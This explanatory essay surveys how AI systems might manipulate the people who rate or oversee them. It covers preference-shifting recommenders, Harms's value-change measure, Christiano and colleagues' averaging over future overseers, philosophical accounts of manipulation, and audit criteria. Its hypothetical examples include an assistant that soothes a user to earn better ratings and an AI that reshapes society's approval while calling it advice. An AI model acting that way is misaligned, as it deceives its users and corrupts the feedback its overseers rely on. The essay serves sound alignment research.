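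But users' preferences continued to drift, although the system no longer had an incentive to change them. Even a completely random recommender changed them somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed people the same topics more often.

Something similar could happen with real people. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user for whom the most interesting content would also be radicalising. A system built only to interest this user will radicalise them just as surely as one that gains from their radicalisation. The researchers suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already withstand competing attempts to change them, but they cannot prove this. Alice's case seems less promising, because an assistant that ignores everything it gains from her later contentment can still soothe her to get a better next rating.

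### Harms's measure and Byrnes's objection

One could penalise the change itself, whether or not the AI had a reason to cause it. In 2024 Max Harms, who works on making AI systems correctable, proposed a measure that compares a person's values under the AI's policy with their values if the AI did nothing. If V stands for the person's values, π for the AI's policy and π₀ for inaction, the comparison is

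sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

which is 1 if the two probability distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. Harms multiplied this by a measure of how much the AI empowers the person, so that an AI could not make up for rewriting someone's values by giving them more power.

Harms offered the comparison as a stopgap and acknowledged that it would discourage the AI from helping people change in ways they would endorse, even through conversations "as benign as talking about the history of philosophy". Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, thought Harms had understated the problem. Byrnes pointed out that even plain, true information can change what a person wants. An AI that had to avoid changing what people want could therefore tell them very little.

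Harms replied in the comments that the measure concerns *terminal* values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and leaves the AI free to change the person's plans. The AI could tell Harms that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there. But it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. He also described hearing about an accident while driving home from work, which changed his route but not how he judged the possible outcomes.

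Byrnes accepted that his objection might have been overstated and added a note to his post. He still didn't think the measure would help with the kind of AI he studies, which would learn roughly as a brain does. He didn't know a good way to give such a system a goal as abstract as respecting the difference between terminal values and plans.

Harms's reply works for the closed shop, but the distinction may miss some kinds of manipulation. Alice's assistant may have soothed her by convincing her that the risk to her health was small. She still values her health as much as before, so comparing her values would not reveal the manipulation. The empowerment part of the formula might, since false beliefs about her health make her less able to protect it. But Harms later found that this part could reward an AI for making the world worse by most people's standards, and discarded the whole formula.

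The pig stories raise the opposite problem. Even if they are true and Harms would be glad to have heard them, the measure would still count against an AI that told them, because he would have cared less about pigs if it had not told them.

### What would have happened otherwise

All these methods need an account of the world in which the AI did nothing, and that world may be strange. If Alice's assistant stopped responding, she would probably replace it. Harms noticed that the replacement might change her values, and the real assistant would then be under pressure to reproduce those changes.

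Without the AI, other people and systems would still try to change the overseer. Suppose that if the AI did nothing, a website would permanently turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist after one step. Under natural shifts reward, influenced Bob then judges every step after the first. Over three steps, the AI gets the most reward by leaving him alone once and then exposing him twice, for a total of 10 + 100 + 100 = 210. It does this even if the real Bob never visits the website and still hates conspiracy theories.

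Objectives that try to keep people as they would have been are even worse in this case. If an AI with such an objective happened to keep Bob away from the website, it would have to convert him itself. Harms accepted a mild version of this in the exchange with Byrnes, saying that the AI could tell the pig stories after all if they were needed to offset some other pressure on his values. Such an AI also can't protect people from manipulation, even if they ask it to, because they would have been manipulated without it.

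Harms suggested comparing the AI's behaviour with only a brief period of inaction. If the AI froze for one minute, Alice wouldn't replace it, and Bob would still have whatever protection it had already given him. But comparing over such a short period makes gradual influence hard to detect. An assistant that soothes Alice a little each day leaves her barely calmer than a day of silence would, and the next day's comparison starts from the calmer Alice.

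Nobody can check what Alice would have wanted had the AI not acted. Developers could withhold an assistant from a random group of people and see how their preferences develop, which would give a good estimate of the average effect but wouldn't reveal what Alice in particular would have wanted. Path-specific objectives are harder to estimate, because they combine the consequences of one action with the state of mind that would have followed another. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify such effects without further assumptions.

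Even if the assistant perfectly estimates what the overseer would have wanted had it not acted, that hypothetical overseer might know too little to judge. Suppose the assistant notices from Alice's food diary that one of her staple foods makes her ill. Without the assistant, she would never have suspected it, so the hypothetical Alice would object to the assistant leaving that food off the shopping list. The real Alice knows why it is missing and approves, but her approval doesn't count because it depends on what the assistant told her.

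The designer could let the hypothetical Alice hear the evidence before she judges. Someone would then have to choose which facts to give her and how to present them, and in this case only the assistant has the facts.

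## Averaging over the overseer's possible future selves

An overseer who has learned from an AI may judge better than one who hasn't, but the AI may also have manipulated them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, suggest consulting many possible future versions of the overseer instead of one. If almost all of them reject a plan and one strongly approves of it, the plan scores badly, even if nobody can find a flaw in how that version reached its view.

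The suggestion comes from the appendices. The main text is about getting an AI to reveal what it knows. In its central example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. The AI may know that a plan ends with a fake diamond in front of the camera, and Christiano and colleagues want it to answer honestly when someone asks whether the real one is still there. They consider only questions that people already understand and that have clear answers, and call this *narrow elicitation*.

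Honest answers of this kind would reveal that the happy people on camera are actors, but not that a skilled talker had gradually changed someone's values, or that a virus had done so with few visible symptoms. This is because the person asking cannot tell a plan that works by unfamiliar means from ordinary chance. Christiano and colleagues doubt that their methods could answer the broader question of whether something has influenced a person in a way that person wouldn't approve of. Averaging doesn't need an answer, but it does rely on such manipulation being rare unless someone chooses their actions very carefully to cause it.

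### The paperclip advertisement

Suppose a brilliant marketer, whose only goal is to fill the world with paperclips, picks a ten-second ad to show one viewer. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends their time making them. They can look back over those five years of thinking and find nothing wrong. If the viewer's AI is scored by what the viewer finally concludes, it has no incentive to warn them about the ad and some incentive to help them make paperclips.

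An overseer judging in foresight would catch this ad. But Christiano and colleagues want later selves to settle questions that the present self cannot, such as whether some alien form of life matters morally. A surprising conclusion on such a question might be a discovery. A realistic bad future would also be less obvious than one full of paperclips. Christiano and colleagues call such a future "flourishing-prime" because it is very hard to tell from flourishing.

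The viewer does know beforehand that they don't much care which ad they see. So the AI can predict how they would turn out after each ad the marketer might have chosen, and what each of these later selves would think of a life spent making paperclips. Almost all of them would think it was a bad idea.

Christiano and colleagues give no formula, but a simple version is easy to write. If n futures look equally good to the person beforehand, and θ_w is their later cognitive state in future w, then the averaged score of an outcome x is

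U(x) = (1/n) Σ_w R_θ_w(x)

In a hypothetical example, the marketer considers 1,000 ads, exactly one of which turns the viewer into a paperclip enthusiast. The ratings are the same as Bob's for conspiracy theories.

| Outcome being judged | Rating by the self who saw the chosen ad | Rating by each of the other 999 | Average of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life of making paperclips | 100 | −100 | −99.8 |
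| An ordinary life | −100 | 10 | 9.89 |

An AI scored by the average would not help make paperclips, though one scored by the single realised self would. With these ratings, helping make paperclips gets the higher average score only if more than 11/31 of the ads (about 35%) would convert the viewer. Decoupled approval had the same threshold in Bob's case, but the marketer can't change that share by choosing a particular ad.

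A plain average can let one person's extreme rating outweigh those of the other 999. If the converted viewer rated paperclips at 1,000,000 instead of 100, the average would rise to 900.1. A designer could limit the size of the ratings or take the median, but either choice would also reduce the influence of a later self who had good reason to feel strongly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining the views of different possible people raises questions that are "not straightforward", but they expect these to have answers.

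The result also depends on which ads count as possible. If the marketer had considered 1,000 slight variations on the ad that works, nearly all the later selves would love paperclips. The average needs a wide and fairly neutral range of alternatives, and someone has to choose that range.

### Judges from another future

An AI might itself manipulate the overseer, without any marketer. Christiano and colleagues want an AI to gather money and other resources that people can later use as they see fit. It makes sense to ask people in the future whether a plan for doing this succeeded, because they will understand events better than anyone does now. But making money in a competitive economy is hard, and it might be much easier to make those people delighted with whatever they have.

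The proposal therefore requires that the person who evaluates a world not live in it, which decouples the feedback. Someone in one possible future judges another future by asking today's AI what it predicts will happen there. If the AI has made the people in that future easy to please, their pleasure doesn't raise its score.

This protects a world's score from changes to its own inhabitants, but it doesn't help if the judge has been manipulated too. For example, a judge manipulated into loving paperclips in one future would also approve of the paperclips in any other. The proposal therefore also needs to average over judges, so that no single judge determines the score. Christiano and colleagues mention the further complication that the judge's preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world being judged.

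### Handing authority to tomorrow's self

In the proposal, these later judges get their authority one step at a time. The present overseer can't assess the distant future and doesn't try to. They choose only whom to trust next, usually a version of themselves from about a day later.

Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock the overseer's door tonight. It predicts what tomorrow's overseer would be like in each case, and the present overseer asks simple questions about both. If one future overseer has eaten and the other has missed a meal, the present overseer will probably choose the one who has eaten, called H₁. The AI then predicts whom H₁ would choose from the same set of possible worlds, and this person is H₂. The process continues through H₃, H₄ and so on to the last person in the chain, H_limit. The AI then takes the action it predicts H_limit would like best.

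Nobody in the chain has to judge a world far stranger than their own. In an example Christiano gave later, a person today wants to know about 2030. Someone in 2028 first confirms that 2029 is going well, and then the person today asks someone in 2029 whether 2030 looks good.

Because the future is uncertain, each link is a probability distribution over people. A viewer who is indifferent among the 1,000 ads has no reason to trust one resulting self over another, so the paperclip enthusiast gets only a thousandth of the authority. The overseer may even prefer a distribution to a favourite candidate, because the most appealing candidate may be unusually likely to choose badly.

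Instead of choosing a version of themselves, the overseer could pick someone wiser, especially if they were about to die, or hand the decision to a machine. They could also take more time before handing it to anyone. Christiano and colleagues suggest having two AI systems debate which candidate deserves trust, with each supporting its claims by questioning the AI that makes the predictions. The debate would help the overseer notice what matters, but the debaters could also influence the overseer.

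Christiano and colleagues think an AI doesn't need to predict in detail what H_limit would say after thousands of such steps, which it could hardly do. Whatever future people turn out to want, they will be unhappy if they have lost the power to get it, so the AI can keep them safe, acquire resources and wait for instructions. This assumes that the AI can keep people safe and fairly happy without much hindering its other plans, and that people are content to have AI systems do only the basics in the meantime. Both assumptions look much less plausible if rival AI systems gain an advantage by neglecting people's safety.

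Even if the predictions are good, small errors at each step could add up to a large one. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already run this risk, since their choices today help determine who they will be tomorrow. That is true, so the method can be imperfect and still be no worse than ordinary life. But in ordinary life, people can find out that a choice went badly and try to recover. If the AI acts now on a prediction of H_limit's opinion, an error in a predicted step may affect what it does before anyone has lived through that step.

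Someone in the chain may also find that the AI has left them in a bad position, perhaps with no way to get food that night. They would rather the AI had acted differently earlier than choose a successor from the options left. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to learn from such regrets, but say that doing so considerably complicates the proposal.

### Questions about futures that never happen

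To average over 1,000 ads, the AI has to work out what the viewer would have become after seeing each of the 999 ads they were not shown. To predict the chain of delegates, it has to answer questions such as how the overseer would reply next week if the AI took one action now and another later. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether it is reasonable to ask this of an AI, even one that answers honestly about the future it expects. Their main reason for optimism is that any system that plans far ahead must consider such questions at least implicitly.

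This is easiest when the alternatives are the AI's own possible actions, because it has to compare those anyway. It is harder when they are the marketer's. The viewer's AI has to include the ads the marketer could have chosen, because if it treats the chosen ad as fixed, the viewer will be a convert in every future it considers. An AI as capable as the marketer may be able to work out what each ad would do, but a less capable one may know only in general terms that someone is choosing ads with great care. Christiano and colleagues hope the same general reasoning would let it estimate how the viewer would have turned out otherwise, which they call plausible but far from certain.

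Averaging works less well when several manipulators share a goal, as Christiano pointed out in a later discussion with Wei Dai. Suppose two marketers both want more paperclips, and the second steps in whenever the first fails. Averaging over the first marketer's ads alone then achieves nothing, because the viewer ends up loving paperclips whichever of the 1,000 ads they see.

The AI would have to vary both marketers' choices. If each has 1,000 ads and one that works, only 1,999 of the 1,000,000 combinations include a working ad, so the average is again strongly against paperclips. But to calculate it, the AI must imagine the second marketer choosing without regard to whether the first succeeded, which a competent marketer wouldn't do. Christiano didn't know whether varying everyone's decisions was realistic. He suspected that if it failed, it would fail in mundane cases too, and he didn't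 think it was exotic for many manipulators to push in the same direction.

The do-nothing baseline requires fewer alternatives, but it would include the marketer's ad. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues say they do not trust whatever would have happened by default.

### When the normal condition is the exception

Averaging assumes that unusual conclusions have unusual and suspect causes. Christiano and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. Suppose people think clearly only in the kind of air they are adapted to, and in slightly different air they lose their judgment so gradually that an observer would see nothing obviously wrong.

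An AI that considers many possible atmospheres would find that people go mad in most of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 mixtures of gases look equally harmless, and only the normal one keeps people sane. If sane people rate some destructive project −100 and everyone else rates it 100, the average rating is 98. The AI would conclude that the project is good and that the people breathing normal air are the outliers.

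The calculation is the same as for the ad. In both cases, one future in a large set leads to a different opinion, and the method cannot distinguish a future that contains a manipulator from one that contains the only conditions under which people can think.

Christiano and colleagues would use the average by default but let good arguments override it. One such argument is that a situation closely resembles the conditions people have historically lived in. The AI could keep people in familiar conditions where possible, shield them from some changes, or agree with other AI systems to make changes slowly, even if it didn't understand why strange air drives people mad. They regard this as a general problem of rapid technological change, not mainly one of alignment, and expect cautious, fairly simple reasoning to be enough because there is no intelligent opponent.

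Familiar social conditions are harder to define than familiar air. Dai has suggested that the habits of thought behind good reasoning spread largely through competition, because societies that lacked them lost wars or fell behind in living standards. Without that pressure, those habits might drift as fashions do. If most possible societies drifted into the same errors, averaging over them would favour those errors, just as it favours the madness caused by strange air.

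Christiano saw little evidence that permanent decline of this kind would be widespread. When Dai guessed that bad deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by well over half, Christiano estimated the loss at roughly 20%, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid. Both figures are guesses, but even a 20% loss is large for a process that is supposed to supply the AI's goals.

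### Listing the influences people want

Averaging discounts good influences too. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 would include a true and decisive argument that changes how someone treats animals. As with the ad, the self who heard the argument gets a thousandth of the weight. Dai asked Christiano why the method wouldn't screen out a friend's good arguments along with the bad ones. Christiano agreed that if the method worked well, it would screen out anything that significantly changed a person's values unless the person had specifically wanted it.

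The exception is important because people don't regard eating lunch and swallowing a random arrangement of atoms as equally good, so the AI has no reason to average over the two. In a later comment, Christiano said he had in mind something closer to a list, drawn up in advance, of the influences people do want, rather than people inspecting each action for signs of manipulation. The list would include normal food and air, which would deal with the atmosphere example, at least for hazards someone had thought to rule out.

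With the list, the overseer needs to know what helps them think well, and no longer has to recognise every trick, including tricks nobody has invented yet. Anything they leave out has little effect on the AI's goals, so overlooking a danger does no harm, but a benefit they forget is lost until someone adds it.

However, entries on the list are bound to be broad. Alice might ask for evidence about her health, which would let her assistant tell her that one of her staple foods makes her ill, but also let it choose which evidence she hears. Averaging over everything the assistant could have told her might remove the effect of that choice, but if only one fact in 1,000 concerns that food, averaging would also remove most of that fact's effect.

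The entry for other people is the hardest to write. People develop their views through conversation, and they need one another to learn, settle disagreements and stay sane. But they also compete in those conversations for allies and status, and each has a motive to filter what they say or play on the others' fears. A friend with a powerful AI adviser could do this far more effectively, and might not think of it as manipulation. Christiano credits Dai with much of this worry.

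Christiano has suggested that people could reflect separately until they are wise enough to judge whom to trust, talk only with those they already trust, or agree early on not to use powerful AI advisers. Each option has drawbacks. People who reflect alone stop learning from one another and may find it hard to reunite, since any of them may have become hostile in the meantime. An agreement would have to be made before the advisers are widely used, and Christiano warned that time was running out.

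Dai has also argued that values are in large part a status game, and that people avoid saying so because it would lower their status. If so, someone listing the influences they want may choose the ones that make them look good while sincerely believing that those influences help them think. Dai thinks a solution would require a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about philosophical questions, convincing enough that everyone came to accept it.

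## Telling advice from manipulation

Someone listing the influences they want would probably include advice and leave out manipulation, so they would need to tell the two apart. A designer who wants to forbid feedback tampering, or to limit how far an AI may shift a person's views, would need to do the same. People make this distinction every day without defining it, but a developer training a system to respect it needs a more exact standard, because the system may find kinds of influence that no human has tried.

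### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sorts most philosophical accounts into three groups. Manipulation may bypass a person's reason, trick them or put pressure on them. Three cases show how far each account reaches:

- *The plane.* Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, imagine someone who doesn't want another person to board a plane, and so tells them about recent crashes. Every report is true.
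- *The phone.* A teenager nags a parent for a new phone until the parent gives in.
- *The diet.* Alice's assistant soothes her worries about her health for months, until she is content to eat badly.

None of the three cases literally bypasses reason, in the way people imagine subliminal advertising changing behaviour without any thought at all. The traveller thinks about the crashes, and the parent decides that the phone is worth some peace. A popular version of the account therefore says that manipulation is *hidden* influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define it as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits Alice, who reads every soothing message but may never notice the pattern. It also fits the traveller if they don't realise why they are hearing about crashes, but it doesn't fit the teenager, whose methods and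 aims are both obvious.

Another definition counts any influence that works by something other than reasons as manipulation. This covers too much, because it includes things few people would call manipulation. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may frighten smokers without telling them anything new, and people dress up for job interviews to make an impression that one day's clothes can hardly justify.

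On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, which need not be a false belief. Robert Noggle (1996) proposed that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is most relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. This fits the plane example well, because the traveller believes nothing false but gives the crashes too much attention. Alice's calm is faulty if her health is in danger.

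Someone then has to judge how much attention crashes deserve and how worried Alice ought to be. Philosophers disagree about whether to base that judgment on the influencer's own opinion or on the facts. If the influencer's opinion counts, a person who sincerely thinks planes are very dangerous isn't manipulating Alice by dwelling on crashes. An auditor applying this standard to an AI would have to know what the system believes, while an auditor relying on the facts would have to know the right answer to whatever the AI and the person were discussing.

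The pressure account explains the phone example. Nagging makes it unpleasant to refuse, though not so unpleasant that a reasonable person would have to give in, which would be coercion. But the account doesn't explain the examples of the traveller and Alice, because nobody makes it unpleasant for them to refuse.

| Account | True reports of crashes | Nagging for a phone | Soothing Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
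| Hidden influence | Yes, if the traveller doesn't see the purpose | No | Yes, if she misses the pattern |
| Trickery | Yes, if the reports cause undue worry | Usually no | Yes, if she ought to be worried |
| Pressure | No | Yes | No |

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers all three cases, but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle (2025) suggests that both work by getting people to make mistakes. The parent's mistake is acting against their own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any strict definition exists. He thinks people call an influence manipulation when it resembles operating a machine, and that the resemblance comes in degrees. More practically, Anne Barnhill (2022) suggests identifying the feature that makes people suspicious of a particular influence and asking whether it is a problem.

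An AI has to choose some words, but that doesn't by itself make it acceptable to choose them in order to steer a person's decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a surgeon who can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the first figure. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to mention one first, so some influence may be unavoidable. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other either, but that doesn't entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

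### Explaining something uses the same methods

But good teachers also influence their students deliberately. Stuart Armstrong, who led the work on riggable learning, has argued for this reason that telling manipulation from explanation requires some knowledge of human values.

A well-meaning AI that wants to tell a less intelligent person something important will simplify it by leaving out details, including some that are arguably relevant, stressing whatever helps the person see the point, and playing down whatever would confuse them. A clever manipulator does the same things. Requiring the AI to be truthful doesn't help much, because it can mislead with true statements. Armstrong thinks it could manipulate someone even while telling them the whole truth, by choosing the order in which it presents the facts.

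The remaining difference seems to be that people understand the situation better after an explanation. But understanding is hard to measure, and a developer who rewards an AI for producing it gives the AI a reason to aim for a particular state of mind in people. This test also depends only on the result, while people usually object to manipulation because of its methods.

Advice that improves a person's understanding may still be manipulative. A researcher who discussed the argument with Armstrong gave an example, adapted here to Alice. Suppose she is choosing between two exercise classes. She expects a benefit of 1 from the first and 2 from the second, while the true figures are ½ and ⅔. Both estimates are too high, but she picks the better class. Her assistant then gives her plenty of accurate evidence about the second class and none about the first. She correctly lowers her estimate for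 the second to about ⅔, still expects 1 from the first, and switches to the worse class, even though her beliefs are now more accurate. If the assistant did this on purpose, it seems fair to call it manipulation.

One objection is that teachers test understanding all the time. Armstrong replied that some religious groups regard secular schools as indoctrination. Learning more about the world tends to change people's values as well as their knowledge, for example by making them more individualistic and less attached to tradition. He welcomes most of these changes but understands why others would not. Someone who calls the result education has already judged the changes acceptable.

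Armstrong thinks that a definition of manipulation would need only part of our values, and that developers could still ban some extreme practices. An AI whose values were close to ours would have less need to manipulate us. The researcher who gave the example about evidence added that the failure of simple definitions doesn't prove that no definition exists.

### What an auditor would have to measure

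Carroll, Chan and colleagues set out four criteria that people use to define manipulation, rather than offering a single definition. They ask how anyone could check each criterion in an AI system.

| Criterion | What it asks | What an auditor would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does changing the person raise the system's reward in training? | The whole training set-up, including the data |
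| Intent | Does the system plan around its effect on the person? | What the system predicts and what it is aiming at |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | How well the person understands the system |
| Harm | Is the person worse off than they would have been? | What would have happened otherwise, and what counts as worse |

A system with an incentive to manipulate people may never learn to act on it, and a language model with no such incentive may still copy manipulative behaviour from novels in its training data. Causal diagrams help an auditor look for incentives, but the auditor has to decide what goes into the diagram, such as whether to represent a person's beliefs and preferences separately. The AI may represent people differently, so its plans might not look like plans to change anyone's mind, even if they have that effect.

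Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. The system doesn't have to be conscious. Hal Ashton, their co-author, had earlier proposed a test based on criminal law, in which an AI intends a result if it has other options, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. To apply this test to a chatbot, an auditor would have to find that foresight inside a neural network.

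It may be easier to test for intent by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the system adapts. If soothing messages stopped working on Alice but jokes still calmed her, and the assistant switched to jokes, that would be evidence that it was trying to calm her. Dropping intent from the definition of manipulation would make this test unnecessary, but the definition would then include accidents. For example, a system that tries random actions during training might take a harmful, covert action once and never repeat it.

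Covertness looks easier to check because an auditor can ask people what they noticed, though their answers may be unreliable. People can be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it tried to change their minds may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear what people have to be unaware of for a system to count as covert. If the training process counts, almost every chatbot is covert, but if only the fact that they are dealing with an AI counts, no clearly labelled chatbot is.

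Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. When someone knows about an influence, they call it persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. That would make the teenager's nagging coercion, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia treats nagging as a standard example of manipulation. Two auditors could therefore agree on what an AI did to someone and still classify it differently.

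Newer work still commonly treats manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that is hidden from them. The study measures short-term changes in belief and tests whether an interface that discloses manipulation can reduce them. That measure makes sense in an experiment with an AI built to pursue a hidden objective, but in ordinary use good advice changes beliefs too. The definition may also miss Alice's assistant, because she could know that its developers trained it to satisfy her.

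Harm raises the most disagreement. When a country makes people opt out of organ donation instead of opting in, registrations rise sharply, partly because changing a default takes effort. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, and others would say it harms people by bypassing their deliberation. An auditor who compares people with how they would have been without the AI must also decide what they would have had instead. For a social media feed, the alternative could be a random feed, a competitor's feed or no social media. And if people would have become more politically extreme on their own, the auditor must decide whether a system that prevented this harmed them.

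Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid these judgments, but it would make every tutoring program manipulative. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find it more promising to ask people about the influence itself. A company could ask its users how much time they want to spend on the service next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The soothing would probably have failed the first check, though it would pass the second because Alice is content. The company would still have a motive to ignore answers when acting on them would reduce its profits.

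### One set of numbers, two verdicts

A formal model may not settle these disputes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues model Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories and Diana's nudges to exercise with the same numbers, and use the pair to ask whether any general objective could distinguish such cases.

They suppose for the sake of argument that the right answer is to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. If a single environment starts the AI at random in one case or the other, an objective that depends only on the model's structure has to treat the two alike, so it gets Bob's case wrong if it favours influence and Diana's wrong if it favours inaction.

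Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on the model leaving out what makes the cases different, such as exercise being good for Diana and conspiracy theories being bad for Bob. But they argue that nobody could collect all the relevant information in practice, particularly for something like a social media service, which can influence a person's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

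The objection has some force, because both stories use a single symbol for the AI's influence, whether the AI tells a lie, makes an argument or sends a reminder. A more detailed model could distinguish these methods. Someone would still have to decide which ones are acceptable, because the mathematics doesn't determine that.

The model also lets people rate actions and outcomes but not changes in themselves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that a future version could let people rate those changes too. Diana might dislike a nudge when she is tired but still be glad to become someone who wants to exercise, while Bob would presumably hate to become a conspiracy theorist. The difference between the two cases would then come from their own ratings instead of from the designer, although an AI could influence those ratings as well.

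### Byrnes on manipulation and free will

Steven Byrnes, who criticised Harms's measure of changes in a person's values, suspects that the everyday idea of manipulation is confused. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he traces that idea to intuitions about free will.

In Byrnes's example, someone deceives a man called Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. People feel that the deceiver really pressed the button, using Ahmed as an instrument. Byrnes thinks they trace the action back to the person whose will started it. People intuitively treat a will as the start of a chain of causes, so a want feels less like a person's own if something else explains it. For example, a hungry man who learns that a hormone from his empty stomach is making him want food may feel slightly like a puppet.

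People's wants always have causes, including biology, upbringing and what other people have said. So Byrnes argues that the better someone can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether a decision came from that person or from outside. An AI that could foresee how Alice would respond to every possible sentence might come to see her as someone balancing a pile of rocks sees the rocks, without wondering whether it was letting her be herself.

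People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. Byrnes points out that people who become good at influencing others generally use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership. He fears that an AI with a strong goal of its own would do the same. It could gradually shift what a whole society approves of, while sincerely classifying each step as helpful advice.

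Byrnes worries that an AI could ignore the idea of manipulation in the way a NASA engineer ignores the illusion that the moon follows people as they walk. The illusion is harmless because the engineer's calculations use a better model of the moon. An AI's plans would similarly use its best model of people, so if manipulation is a confused idea that belongs only to a worse model, it won't restrain those plans.

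Several commenters on the essay thought Byrnes had given up too much. One gave an example of deception that doesn't mention free will, in which A tells H something false and H acts on it, serving what A wants instead of what H wants. Byrnes agreed that particular examples needn't mention free will, but he thought this one relied on A targeting H's choices and on an observer who takes H's side. He also accepted that a muddled everyday idea can have a precise counterpart, as wanting does in mathematical accounts of optimisation, but he claims nobody has found a useful one for manipulation.

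Lying to Ahmed is different from telling him the truth, even if someone can predict how he will respond to each. A perfect model of him would include a false belief about the button only if he had been lied to. Byrnes's argument is stronger in cases like the plane, where every belief is true and the question is whose purposes the selection of facts served.

### An AI that doesn't mind what you conclude

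Besides Harms's measure, Byrnes went through the other existing proposals in search of a definition that would hold up inside a very capable AI. He thought it worth comparing a person's views with what they would conclude after ideal reflection, but had no idea how to give an AI such an abstract goal. He rejected several others:

- *Learning from its own case.* An AI might learn what it means to avoid being manipulated itself, and then apply the idea to people. But an AI that wants paperclips resists manipulation only because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. People are still working out what they want, and an AI with a fixed goal has no experience of that.
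- *Predictable ends, unpredictable means.* Abram Demski (2022) developed an idea of Yudkowsky's that an agent is something whose results are easier to predict than its actions. Someone whom an AI had brainwashed into loving paperclips, and who pursued them cleverly, would still fit this description.
- *Having little impact.* An AI could avoid changing people's goals because such changes have large effects. Good advice can have large effects too.
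- *Copying human judgment.* An AI could learn which influences people call good and bad. Byrnes isn't sure that this would fail, but he worries that people's judgments would shift under the AI's influence.

The proposal he liked best is an AI that gives people relevant information and has no preference about what they end up wanting. This matches everyday intuitions, because such an AI doesn't choose facts to push the listener towards a particular result. It would rule out the selected plane crashes, and also Alice's assistant if it was aiming at her contentment.

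Byrnes rejected it because he thinks such an AI couldn't explain anything difficult. He believes the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and get people to understand them. That takes an explainer who notices that the listener is confused, cares about it and tries something else. What people believe affects what they want, so an AI that plans how to correct someone's beliefs is also partly planning what they will want.

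One commenter suggested a compromise in which the AI would aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, without trying to steer them toward a particular conclusion. If someone understood an argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not try to change their mind. This answers much of Byrnes's objection. A biology teacher can work hard to make pupils understand the case for evolution without trying to make them accept it. But the AI would still need a way to measure understanding, which Armstrong saw as the difficulty, and it would choose which arguments to explain.

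Another commenter would let the AI pursue further consequences only openly. For example, if it is helping to write the document that tells future models how to behave, and thinks the current wording may be misread, it should leave a note saying so rather than frame the whole discussion to bring about different wording.

A third suggested checking whether the outcome depends on the listener. An AI trying to get everyone to choose pink ponies will adapt its arguments to each person, and everyone will end up choosing pink ponies. An adviser's clients make different choices because they want different things. Identical outcomes would be a useful warning sign, and an auditor could look for them by comparing many conversations. They can't define manipulation, though, because a good maths teacher also leads every pupil to the same answer.

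### Wentworth's argument from subgoals

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied with a reason to think that a precise definition exists, though nobody has found it. In his view, general intelligence works by breaking problems into smaller ones. A mind with a large goal passes subgoals to its parts, which may pass on subgoals of their own. A part could often do better on its subgoal by taking over another part and making it work on the same thing. If this happened all the time, the mind could never finish anything complicated, so any mind built this way must have some means of stopping its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guessed that different minds would arrive at much the same solution, and that humans may already use it without being able to describe it. He called the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't identify the solution.

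Byrnes restated the puzzle with a wet sweater. A woman wants to look nice tonight, so she wants to dry her sweater in ten minutes. The only way is the dryer's hottest setting, which would shrink it. The puzzle is why the part of her that is drying the sweater doesn't delete the goal of looking nice. Byrnes thinks she has no such separate part. Her attention moves around a plan as it would around a large painting, while the rest of the plan stays in the background. Looking nice is all she cares about, so she chooses it whenever the two goals conflict.

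Wentworth answered that deleting the goal wouldn't dry the sweater anyway. The danger is that drying it would take over attention she needs for other things. People do become absorbed in a subgoal and forget why they took it on. Byrnes agreed, but said that they later notice they have missed their real goal, feel bad about it and learn.

He drew only a familiar lesson for AI, that it should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind, drop any plan that would upset the supervisor, and learn from its mistakes when it upsets the supervisor anyway. Such an AI resembles Christiano's approval-directed agent, and it has the same weakness if it can change what upsets the supervisor.

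Wentworth's argument is a good reason not to rule out a definition, but the solution inside a mind may not carry over to people and AI systems. The woman's subgoals all serve a goal she already has, which provides a standard for judging when one has gone too far. Alice and her assistant have no higher goal that they both serve, and what Alice wants is the thing in dispute.

### Rules for developers and courts

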